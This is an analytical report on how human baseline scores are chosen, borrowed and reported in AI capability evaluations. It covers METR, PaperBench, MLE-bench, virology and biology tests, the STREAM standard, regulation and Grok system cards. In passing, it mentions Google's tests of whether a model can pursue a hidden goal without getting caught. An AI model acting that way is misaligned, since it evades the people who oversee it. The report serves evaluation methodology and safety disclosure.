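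Counting only successes makes hard tasks look shorter. If ten people try a task, and five finish in about four hours while five give up, METR would rate it as a four-hour task. A model that succeeds in half its runs would match the people's success rate but get a time horizon of only four hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

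Kwa and colleagues kept the method because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move to a task where they expected to earn more. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, but when the researchers applied their own formula to the people, the human time horizon was about 1.5 hours, which they considered artificially low.

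Others have tried to use the human failures anyway. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a comparison with imperfect human success rates is still better than a fixed 50% target. But the results are extremely sensitive to the baseline. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which people become more reliable than the model. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

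Human times also depend on who does the task. In a small experiment on problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, so a repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes could count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, accordingly warns that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take in a familiar job.

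In January 2026 one of the study's main authors published a list of corrections to common misreadings (METR, 2026). The author wrote that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, and that using an ordinary average of the successful times would raise the human times by about 25%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

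The author still defended the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a large error in the human times would barely change the slope. But most of the longer tasks have no measured human time, and if METR has misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The problem grows as models improve, because the short tasks with good human data no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

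By March 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, and their human times were still a mixture of observed and estimated values. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR considers letting a task's difficulty for models differ from its human time. METR calls the effect unclear but thinks it is relatively unlikely to push results outside the published intervals, which are very wide.

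### PaperBench: the best of three

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. Another model grades the work against a detailed list of requirements. The human baseline is 41.4% after 48 hours.

Eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one produced the human baseline. They had passed a CV check and a technical test, and they worked on the papers they felt most confident about. OpenAI collected three attempts at each of four papers and graded them after a week. Only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks of part-time work, so eight of the twelve attempts ended early. One of the remaining four stopped at 24 hours, so the 48-hour figure of 41.4% is the average of three attempts, each the best of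 three after the first week.

The hours come from timesheets and include time when an experiment ran unattended. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline describes people with the AI tools of early 2025. Reusing it for a new model would mean comparing that model with people helped by much older ones.

On the same three papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The selection here favours the people, unlike in Google's use of RE-Bench. The best model in the main experiment scored 21.0%, but that was an average over all 20 papers with a 12-hour limit, so it can't be compared directly with the people's 41.4%. o1 led in the first hours, and the people overtook it only after about a day.

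### MLE-bench: medals from Kaggle

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's other public test of this kind, reuses human results from 75 past contests instead of recruiting participants. The contests come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given problem. Each AI entry is ranked on the contest's saved leaderboard, and the main score is the share of contests in which the AI would have won at least a bronze medal. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% in contests with 1,000 or more teams and in the top 40% in those with fewer than 250.

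Kaggle contestants often had weeks or months, and could typically submit up to five entries a day and see their scores. The agents had 24 hours and a tool that checked only whether an entry was valid. But the agents could use methods that didn't exist during the older contests, and they might have seen published solutions in training. Chan and colleagues found no sign that this had inflated GPT-4o's scores, but did not guarantee the same for later models.

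The agents also took a slightly different test. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret, so Chan and colleagues usually had to set aside part of the public training data. They checked that sample entries scored about the same on both versions, and they expect the comparison to hold best on average. The number of attempts probably affects the results much more than the change in test data. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight.

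Kaggle leaderboards record real human results, but they do not describe a particular group of experts. When Chan and colleagues checked, only nine people had ever won medals in more than 75 Kaggle contests, so a perfect score would be beyond nearly every human contestant. Beating the median entrant is a much weaker standard. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its system did so in 51.56% of the contests and won many gold medals, and suggests that it can exceed "the majority of human machine learning researchers" on specific complex tasks. The medals show that the system beat most entrants in those contests, but Kaggle entrants are not a sample of machine-learning researchers.

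How AI systems compare with humans also depends on which contests are chosen. The makers of AIDE, an AI system built for Kaggle, had reported that it beat more than half of human competitors. Chan and colleagues found that the best models at the time would have beaten the median competitor in only about 10% of MLE-bench contests, and concluded that the contests they had chosen were harder.

### Estimates that read like measurements

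MLE-bench also contains estimated human times. Chan and colleagues rated a contest as low in complexity if they estimated that an experienced engineer could produce "a sensible solution" in under two hours, excluding the time to train models. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) describes the same contests as "solvable by a human in <2 hours". This wording omits that the time was an estimate and excluded model training, and "solvable" suggests a better result than "a sensible solution".

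Summaries of METR's work can also omit that some of its human completion times are estimates. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method as running experiments with people to obtain completion times. That is true of most tasks in the original study, but the times for 21 tasks were estimated.

For the hardest cyber tests of 2026, the human time may be an estimate rather than a measurement. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that human experts "would need about 20 hours" for it. Only the word "would" suggests that this is the institute's estimate and not the time of people who completed the attack. The same caution applies to developers' own human-hour figures for their internal tests.

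*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* also combines measured and estimated human times on one axis. It applies METR's approach to hacking tasks, using Cybench's first solve times for 40 of them and AI-assisted estimates for the tasks from two easier capture-the-flag collections. A table in the study labels the source of each set. But the Cybench times come from the fastest teams, while METR averages the times of hired individuals. If those individuals would take four times as long as the fastest teams, a model that can only just solve a 30-minute Cybench task would be solving a two-hour task on METR's scale.

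## What three reports of spring 2025 said about their baselines

OpenAI published its *o3 and o4-mini system card* on 16 April 2025, Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 27 June. Each had a fairly detailed section on biology tests, and in October Reed and colleagues compared the three reports with STREAM, the disclosure standard. All three companies had run some version of VCT. OpenAI gave a human score of 40% for it, Anthropic gave 22.1%, and Google gave none.

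### How Reed and colleagues rated the reports

Reed and colleagues chose one report per company, from companies that had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks. Each report had to be public, concern a frontier model, and describe its tests in enough detail to compare with STREAM. Some other companies had released no report on their flagship models, or had written too little about these tests to compare. The three reports were therefore among the better ones of their time, and a random sample would probably have done worse against STREAM.

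STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, tests with a human baseline are assessed on different criteria from tests without one. Reed and colleagues marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A partial mark required everything STREAM's rubric lists as the minimum, and a full mark also required all or most of the further details.

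For most tests, two authors rated the reports independently and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then reviewed the ratings together and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one author rated the Gemini report in the first round, because time was short. The authors sent each company's safety team the ratings for its report and considered any objections before finalising the ratings.

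For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the reports earned a partial or full mark, and for eight of those, at least one earned a full mark. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and its account of some long-form questions on biological threats met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include printing a sample question and stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

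The companies wrote these reports before STREAM came out, so a low count doesn't mean that anyone ignored the standard. Reed and colleagues also accept that reasonable people could rate some items differently. All three had helped to write STREAM, and the STREAM paper by McCaslin and colleagues also lists two SecureBio employees as authors. That connection matters because the study's main example of a poorly explained format is OpenAI's use of SecureBio's own test. But the scores in that example are public, so readers can check the argument without relying on anyone's ratings.

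The narrow scope is a more serious limit. Reed and colleagues examined only the chemical and biological benchmarks in three reports from a few months, so their findings may not hold for cyber tests or newer reports. Their overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed.

### The human scores, test by test

Under STREAM, a report on a test with a human baseline should state who the participants were, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how the researchers got them to do their best. Reed and colleagues published their ratings on these points in a spreadsheet. The table lists the underlying disclosures instead of the ratings.

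| Company and test | Human score | Details about the people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: early version of VCT, single-select | Average 40% | None |
| OpenAI: ProtocolQA, open-ended | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience |
| OpenAI: tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | PhD experts |
| OpenAI: long-form biological risk questions | None | – |
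| Anthropic: VCT, multiple-response | Average 22.1% | "Expert baseliners", with SecureBio's paper as the source |
| Anthropic: four parts of LAB-Bench | FutureHouse's baselines | None |
| Anthropic: bioweapons knowledge questions | Compared question by question | Novices, intermediates and experts, defined by their degrees |
| Anthropic: creative biology | None; SecureBio expected about 10% | Baseline still in development |
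| Anthropic: long-form virology, computational biology | None | – |
| Google: early version of VCT, single-select | None | – |
| Google: three parts of LAB-Bench | None | – |
| Google: WMDP biology and chemistry | None | – |

OpenAI's ProtocolQA entry is the only one that gives the number of people behind its baseline. None of the reports gives the time limit, permitted tools or pay for any of these human scores. Anthropic refers readers to SecureBio and FutureHouse for some of the missing details, but OpenAI gives no such reference for its 40% human score.

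Outside reviewers can disagree about whether a human baseline exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of seven companies' safety tests, lists "AI (& human) baselines" for Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry results. Reed and colleagues found no human scores in those results, and the May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares the model only with other Gemini models on these tests. The Institute may have been referring to a human comparison elsewhere in Google's report.

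Anthropic wrote that LAB-Bench's human baselines provide "clear reference points for capability assessment", but FutureHouse had warned that one of them, the human score on CloningScenarios, might be unreasonably low. Anthropic's threshold required a model to reach the human level on all four parts of the test. Opus 4 did so on three, including CloningScenarios, but fell well short on FigQA, so a higher human score on CloningScenarios would not have changed the outcome. The difference in tools favours the humans, because FutureHouse's biologists could use almost anything except AI chat tools, while Anthropic ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools.

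The baseline for the bioweapons questions was almost a year old. Three groups had answered the 33 questions in summer 2024: people with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in the field, and people with doctorates in it. Anthropic would have considered the threshold reached if a model matched or beat the experts on 27 questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, and two older Claude models beat them on 18 each. Experts graded the answers by hand, which Anthropic thought made the scoring unreliable, so a difference of one question means little. The report omits the number of experts, so readers can't judge the human scores.

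For creative biology, which concerns the engineering of harmless organisms, Anthropic had only a guess from SecureBio's researchers, who expected human experts to score about 10%. Opus 4 averaged 45%. Anthropic labelled the 10% as an expectation and didn't use it as a threshold. Instead, it compared Opus 4 with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 41%, and took the similar scores as weak evidence against a big jump in ability. It also warned that such comparisons can hide gradual progress past an important threshold.

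### VCT in two formats

Developers share VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, which probably explains why all three companies used it. OpenAI tested its models on 350 single-select questions from SecureBio. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. Every model OpenAI tested, including GPT-4o, which was about a year old, beat the human average of 40%.

SecureBio later tested both models with the multiple-response format, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of the earlier results would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

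Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached saturation. Saturation is possible, but a score of 59% leaves a lot of room for improvement unless many of the remaining questions had flawed or disputed answers. Chance could also have hidden a small difference, since a score on 350 questions has a margin of error of about five points either way. The nine-point gap in the harder format is slightly larger than chance alone would usually produce. The question sets also differed a little, so the format may not explain the whole change. The harder version still separated newer models from older ones. In later testing by SecureBio, a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0%, higher than any virologist who had taken the test.

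SecureBio's human score of 22.1% is better documented than OpenAI's 40%, but the virologists took the test in a different format from the one in which o3 scored 59%. Comparing 59% with 22.1% would make o3 look 2.7 times as good as the virologists, when its score in their format was twice theirs.

The 22.1% can't be compared with the 59% because a virologist who misjudges one statement gets no credit in the multiple-response format but may still pick the right answer in the single-select format. The virologists who averaged 22.1% would almost certainly have scored higher on the single-select version, but no published result shows how much higher.

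The models' scores don't give a reliable way to convert the virologists' 22.1% to a single-select score. On the harder format, o3 scored 15 points lower and o1 scored 24 points lower. Adding those losses back to 22.1% gives an estimated single-select score of 37% to 46%, while scaling it up in proportion gives 30% to 37%. OpenAI's 40% falls within the first range and just above the second, so it is a plausible single-select score for experts. If it came from people who took OpenAI's version of the test, it is a better comparison than 22.1%, even without a stated source. But OpenAI's report does not specify which format those people took.

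In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI and Google also used an early set of questions. OpenAI said it used the single-select format but didn't explain how this might affect comparisons with people or between models.

Anthropic published its report after SecureBio's paper and followed the recommended format, so the 22.1% fits its VCT results best. Two smaller differences remain. Anthropic's models saw ten worked examples first (10-shot prompting), while the published conditions for the virologists mention none. Anthropic also describes the test as questions with images, but almost a third of the questions in the final VCT have none. The report doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't tell whether the models took all or only part of the test that produced the 22.1%.

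These differences hardly affected Anthropic's conclusion. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the human average, and Anthropic considered the test saturated. Here "saturated" meant that models had passed the human threshold, although many questions were still too hard for them.

### Adding human scores to Google's chart

Google shuffled the answer choices over 100 runs of each biology and chemistry test and reported the average, so that a model couldn't score higher by favouring, say, the first option. It also labelled its margins of error on VCT, which Reed and colleagues did not find in the other two reports. But Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with experts.

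Elsewhere in the same report, Google did compare the model with humans. It used scores from METR's professionals on RE-Bench, and from people on tests of whether a model can pursue a hidden goal without getting caught. The May version of the card gives two different results for RE-Bench. In the text, the model's average is roughly 10 to 30% of human expert performance. In the summary table, it is 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a good solution written by a person. Google had recalculated the table with METR's method, and the text seems to predate that correction. The two figures use different human reference points, so they can't be compared directly, but they could give readers very different impressions of how close the model was to people.

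Reed and colleagues redrew the biology chart with expert scores from the VCT and LAB-Bench papers and from RAND's study of WMDP to show what human scores would add. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

The redrawn chart has the same problem as comparing 22.1% with 59%, because the virologists took the multiple-response version of VCT and Gemini took the single-select version. Reed and colleagues state this in the caption, but they don't exclude VCT from their count of three wins. VCT is almost certainly one of the three, because if the single-select questions had four options, random guessing would score 25%, above the experts' 22.1%. Without VCT, the chart shows two wins in five tests.

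The paper discusses this problem at length in its next example, but its chart and count still include the mismatched comparison. Someone hurriedly copying human scores from several papers into one chart could easily make the same kind of comparison and leave out the caption.

Reed and colleagues also recommend copying the human results from a test's original paper into the model report as one of the easier improvements. This would have worked reasonably well for LAB-Bench, because Google used the same multiple-choice format that FutureHouse's biologists had taken and already cited the paper. For VCT, the paper in Google's footnote reports a human score for a different format and a slightly different set of questions. Leaving that score out was better than including it without a warning, though a sentence explaining the omission would have helped.

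### ProtocolQA with new experts

OpenAI handled a similar change much better on ProtocolQA. It took 108 of FutureHouse's multiple-choice questions, removed the options and asked for short written answers, explaining that this made the test harder and more realistic. It gave the new version to 19 PhD scientists instead of reusing FutureHouse's human score. Their median score was 42%.

FutureHouse's biologists had scored 79% on the multiple-choice version. Different people took the two versions, perhaps under different conditions, so the format may not account for all of the 37-point difference. Still, the multiple-choice score would clearly have been a poor baseline, because it would have made the models look far below experts, including one version of o3 that beat the median scientist in OpenAI's sample. Pairing the human score with the wrong format exaggerates a model's skill on VCT, but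 on ProtocolQA it would have understated the models' skill, which is the more dangerous error in a safety report.

OpenAI's report omits several details about the new baseline: how the company recruited the scientists, how long they had, whether they could search the internet, and whether each of them answered all 108 questions. Internet access matters because the original protocols are public, and the o3 version that beat the median could browse the web.

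OpenAI also reported a "consensus" score of 54%, which it has continued to use for newer models. The o3 report does not define the term. It may mean the score the scientists would get if OpenAI pooled their answers, which would make it a harder standard than a typical expert's score. The browsing version of o3, trained to answer even unsafe requests, scored above the median expert and below the consensus.

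The tacit knowledge test covers practical details that people normally learn from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. Nearly all of the models that OpenAI plotted scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but below the consensus score (80%), so whether they had reached expert level depended on which baseline a reader chose.

OpenAI's report doesn't specify which human score should count for the safety decision. OpenAI concluded that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but that the models had not yet reached the High level. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI didn't explain how it drew this conclusion from the results or what results would have changed its mind. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports gave concrete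 conditions of that kind. Readers therefore can't tell whether o3 would have been classified differently if it had beaten the consensus score on ProtocolQA, not just the median.

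## Whether a citation is enough: the standards of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's May 2025 report gave the virologists' average score on VCT, 22.1%, and cited SecureBio's paper for the details. This is normal in science, where a paper that uses someone else's measurement seldom describes the method again. STREAM, the disclosure standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, requires more than a citation. A company that uses a human baseline must explain in its own report who took the test, how they scored and under what conditions, even if another group collected the scores and has already described them.

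Someone who applies STREAM grades a single document, and anything that appears only in another document counts as missing. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a model report that leaves out a human baseline included in the benchmark paper. The report fails the criterion, although a reader could find the baseline in the paper. They want outside reviewers to have all the evidence in one place, so that important details don't "slip through the cracks".

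### STREAM's criteria for a borrowed baseline

Three of STREAM's criteria apply to tests with a human baseline. A partial mark is worth half a point and a full mark one point.

| Criterion | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5(i-a): the people | Number of participants; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the researchers recruited them; any likely bias in the sample |
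| 5(i-b): the scores | A suitable summary statistic, such as the mean | Margin of error; the reason for choosing an unusual statistic; important differences between the human test and the model's |
| 5(i-c): the conditions | Time allowed; resources such as internet access | Pay or other incentives; time people actually spent; problems during the test |

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the rule about outside baselines into each of the three.

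A company can follow this rule only to the extent that its source reports the details. If it restates everything about VCT's human baseline from SecureBio's announcement and the later study of novices, it can give the mean, the time limit and the permitted tools, which should earn about half a point on each of 5(i-b) and 5(i-c). For 5(i-a), it can give the number of people and their field, but the announcement describes research experience only for the virologists who wrote the questions. A strict grader would give no points for 5(i-a), so the company would get about one point out of three. A report that printed only "experts: 22.1%" and a link would get half a point.

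The gap between those two grades seems too small, partly because STREAM gives no credit for admitting that a detail is unknown. A company that writes "the source does not give a time limit" gets the same zero as one that ignores the question, though its readers are much better informed. On another criterion, by contrast, a company that never checked its automated grader against human graders can still get full marks by explaining why. Because STREAM has separate criteria for tests without a human baseline, a company might also raise its grade by dropping a poorly documented baseline.

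The minimum requirements also do more to establish where a baseline came from than whether it matches the model's test. A report could print the virologists' 22.1% beside a model's single-select result and still earn half a point on 5(i-b), because differences between the two tests count only towards full credit. For a borrowed baseline, the minimum requirements should cover these differences. A mismatch is more likely when different groups test the people and the model than when one team tests both, and it can reverse the conclusion.

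STREAM requires less detail about other things that companies borrow. If a company uses a public benchmark unchanged, it can meet the minimum on the answer key by naming the benchmark and its designers' institution. It can also name an open-source agent framework instead of describing it, which makes sense because anyone can read the code. The exception for answer keys is harder to reconcile with the rule on human baselines. On VCT, some of the experts' lost points may reflect disagreement with the answer key, so readers need to know about both the key and the virologists to understand the 22.1%.

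These criteria belong to version 1 of STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues called a starting point and expected to revise. Reed and colleagues compared it with the spring 2025 reports partly to learn which recommendations companies would find hard to follow, so that later versions could account for this. It would be sensible for a later version to give reports credit for stating a gap.

### What the cited papers contain

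Citing a paper for the details works only if the paper has them. Before STREAM, *BetterBench* (2024) proposed a scoring scheme for benchmarks that made their makers responsible for reporting these details. A benchmark earns 15 points for stating human performance and explaining how its makers measured it, 10 for stating it without the explanation, and 5 for mentioning it in passing. The explanation should make clear whether the people were average or expert. If benchmark makers did this reliably, companies would have a good argument for citing their papers instead of giving the details themselves.

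Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up recommendations from research on measurement and on AI evaluation, turned them into a checklist, and applied it to 115 human baselines used in evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI robustly, although developers and researchers often describe models as "super-human".

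The recommendations cover how to design, run and report a human baseline, so they are mainly useful to whoever tests the people. A company that wants to reuse someone else's baseline can use the checklist to decide whether the score is good enough. STREAM draws on the same work for several of its requirements. For example, it cites Wei and colleagues on the noise in small samples, and on how shortening a test for people to save money makes their scores less comparable with a model's. Wei and Paskov also gave feedback on STREAM, so the agreement between the two works isn't independent support for either.

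Other reviews suggest that companies may find little to cite. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined papers on language-model benchmarks and found that 146 presented a human baseline and 305 did not. In Kang and colleagues' audit of image benchmarks, only one of the 49 papers with a human baseline stated a time limit. An AI model located the relevant passages and a researcher then checked every entry, so missed passages probably don't explain much of this result. STREAM's minimum for testing conditions includes the time limit, so a company that reused a baseline from any of the other 48 papers would get no credit on that criterion, however faithfully it restated the source.

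Neither a citation nor a requirement to restate the details can supply details that nobody published. With only a citation, though, everyone can assume that the details exist. If someone at the company has to write down the time limit, they will notice that the paper doesn't give one, and can ask the researchers or warn readers.

### The case for citing alone

The case for citation is stronger than STREAM's flat rule suggests. Model reports are already long, and most readers open them to learn about the model. Each retelling can also introduce mistakes. Two accounts from the organisations behind VCT already disagree on how many virologists contributed to it, and a company that paraphrased either one could spread an error. A reader who follows a link gets the original researchers' words and any later corrections. SecureBio, for instance, publishes errata when it finds errors in its reports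 on models, but a company that had copied the wrong figure would go on printing it.

The objection that describing a baseline takes too much space is weak. STREAM's example answers for its three baseline criteria total about 320 words, including details as fine as the bonus for scoring above 70%. A useful description can be far shorter. For VCT, a company could write about 40 words: "Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their expertise. They took the multiple-response version, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and internet access but no help from AI models or colleagues. The model took the same version." At that length, ten borrowed baselines would need roughly a page, which could go in an appendix.

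A company that restates the main facts may copy them wrongly, but it can also cite the source so that readers can check them. Nothing in STREAM discourages citation. The disagreement is only about whether a citation can replace the details.

Stable public sources help less than one might expect, because a paper can stay online unchanged after the test it describes has changed. If OpenAI's or Google's spring 2025 report had included a permanent link to SecureBio's VCT paper, readers would have found a careful account of a test that the models in those reports never took.

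The people who collect a human baseline cannot describe how their test differs from one that a company will run a year later. FutureHouse could not have known that OpenAI would remove the answer options from ProtocolQA. Only the company knows which questions its model saw, how it scored the answers and which tools it allowed. Even if the cited paper is perfect, the company has to compare the two tests and add at least a sentence on how well the baseline fits its own.

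Release deadlines are a more practical worry. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a model came out, which leaves little time to reconstruct details such as how virologists were paid. But a borrowed baseline exists before the new model does, so the company can write the description months ahead, and for a carried-over baseline it already has the text from last time. At release, it still has to check whether its own test has changed since then and whether the sentence on the baseline's fit is still accurate, even when the rest of the description stays the same. A tired team could miss that check and reprint a paragraph that is no longer true.

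### Sensitive details and other people's data

A full account of a biology test might help someone build a weapon, a problem that most scientific papers don't have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into what companies can publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Since the Forum represents AI companies, its view of what is too sensitive to publish deserves some consideration here.

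The Forum puts human baselines, participants' expertise and the full methods for public benchmarks in the public tier. It judges that publishing human baselines "likely would not exacerbate risks", but makes a small exception for companies that prefer to describe participants only in general terms when the results are worrying. It puts detailed threat scenarios in the middle tier and specific model weaknesses in the private tier. On this reading, a company would struggle to justify withholding a time limit or the number of virologists. It would have a better case for withholding details about a few specialists with weapons experience, whom others in the field might be able to identify.

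Under STREAM, a company in such cases loses no marks for withholding sensitive information if its report confirms that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the independent party attests to it. This could work well for a company's own baseline, because an institute could check the specialists' qualifications and confirm that they were real experts without revealing who they were.

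The arrangement is weaker for borrowed baselines, because a company can pass on only what it has, which is often just the published paper. If SecureBio holds the individual scores, it would have to show them to the institute, and it could hardly act as the independent party for its own measurement.

What the independent party confirms also matters. STREAM grades disclosure, not the quality of the tests, so an institute could truthfully confirm that it received a description of a badly mismatched human test. Readers would learn more if the institute stated that the experts and the model answered the same questions under the same scoring, and that it considers the comparison fair. That would take more work, and the institute would have to be willing to publish a judgement under its own name.

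Outside groups have their own good reasons to protect test questions and answers. When SecureBio tests models for companies, it doesn't give them the solutions to its private questions, and it reports only overall statistics so that a developer can't train towards particular tasks. It also keeps some questions secret from everyone outside the organisation. But STREAM's three baseline criteria don't require a group to publish questions, answers or individual scores. A group can publish the number of participants, their background, the time limit and the average score without revealing any part of the test.

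McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators hired by a company should fill in the parts of the STREAM template that they know best. SecureBio could do something similar for borrowed baselines by writing a standard paragraph about its virologists. Each company could then copy that paragraph instead of paraphrasing, and add its own sentence on the baseline's fit. If some details had to stay private, SecureBio could indicate whether the missing material affects the conclusions, as it already does when it removes something from a report on its model assessments.

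### What guides or binds developers

No company has to follow STREAM. Several texts with more official or industry backing mention human baselines, but borrowed baselines fall mostly under their general duties.

The Forum's reporting tiers are the closest thing the companies have to a shared position. They say reports should give the human baseline or participants' performance when a company uses "methodologies involving human participation". That clearly covers a company that recruits its own scientists. It is less clear whether it covers one that only runs its model on a benchmark and copies the expert score from a paper, since no person took part in anything the company did. One could argue that the expert score is part of a public benchmark's methods, which companies should report in full, but the text doesn't settle this. The Forum also records that some experts want more openness when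 a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, which is where a baseline that is too high does the most damage.

Governments' testing institutes have gone a little further. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its guidance on automated tests. For evaluators choosing an existing benchmark, *Best Practice* recommends validated baselines for comparisons between AI and people, and adds that they "should themselves be statistically robust". This applies to borrowed baselines, because an evaluator who picks an existing benchmark usually takes its human score too. A score without a margin of error, like the one in SecureBio's announcement, would be hard to defend under that advice.

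But the guidance is for outside evaluators, not the developers who write model reports, and it does not cover how to interpret results. Interpretation is usually where readers start to have trouble with a borrowed baseline. The guidance builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until 31 March 2026 and is also voluntary.

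*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian government department that covers science and industry, gives advice to evaluators of every kind, including developers. It never mentions human baselines, but its advice on uncertainty would improve many comparisons with people. It recommends a confidence interval for almost every result, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. This caution applies even more strongly if the 87% is the score of a group of experts, because a different group would also have scored differently.

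The European Union's rules have more force. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet binding obligations under the AI Act. Companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will assume that those adhering to the code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* states that signatories must submit a safety report on each model before release.

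The chapter's opening principles and its commitment on safety frameworks contain no rule about human baselines but, as the International Network's guidance points out, an appendix requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity roughly means that a result reflects what the test is supposed to measure, not a quirk of how the test was run. A company that based a safety conclusion on comparing a model's single-select score with a human multiple-response score would have difficulty meeting that requirement. The code therefore applies to borrowed baselines indirectly, when a conclusion depends on one.

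Under the code, companies report to the EU's AI Office, so details about a carried-over baseline could satisfy the regulator and never appear in the public model report. Companies also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" to the model's risks. A company could reasonably rely on this to keep using an old human score, but it would first have to decide that the score was still appropriate. A change in the questions or the answer format would be a good reason to think it wasn't.

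California's *SB 53* (2025) carries civil penalties and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. The law doesn't mention human baselines, so a summary could presumably include an expert score without citing a source. The clause on outside evaluators probably wouldn't require one either, since a group that tested virologists before the model existed did not assess the model.

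The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might well violate that ban if it announced that its model was safely below expert level while knowing that the experts had taken a much easier version of the test. A company that made the same mistake in good faith would be exempt if its statement was reasonable under the circumstances, and a missing time limit would hardly ever be enough to make a statement misleading. The redaction rules add little. They require a developer that removes information from a published document to describe what it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years, but they don't cover details the developer never wrote down.

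SB 53 encourages but does not require disclosures that match industry best practice. It does require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and to comply with it. If a company wrote STREAM's baseline criteria into its framework, it would be legally required to restate the details of the human scores it reuses.

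## One baseline column across successive Grok reports, 2025 to 2026

xAI has used the same few human scores in its reports on three successive Grok models, and other groups collected all of them. In August 2025, xAI quoted two in its report on Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has seven, in a column headed "Human Baseline", and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) keeps six of them. The company also trades as SpaceXAI, and its two reports of summer 2026 appeared under that name. Neither SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) nor SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a human score for any of these tests.

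The table shows the human scores beside the models' results. Grok 4's LAB-Bench scores come from the Grok 4.1 report because xAI did not report them in August. A dash means the report has no score.

| Test | Human score | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 60%, later 55% | 61% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| BioLP-bench | 38% | 47% | 37% | – | – | – |
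| ProtocolQA | 79% | 76% | 79% | 79% | – | – |
| FigQA | 77% | 29% | 34% | 66% | – | – |
| CloningScenarios | 60% | 45% | 46% | 67% | – | – |
| WMDP biology | 61% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
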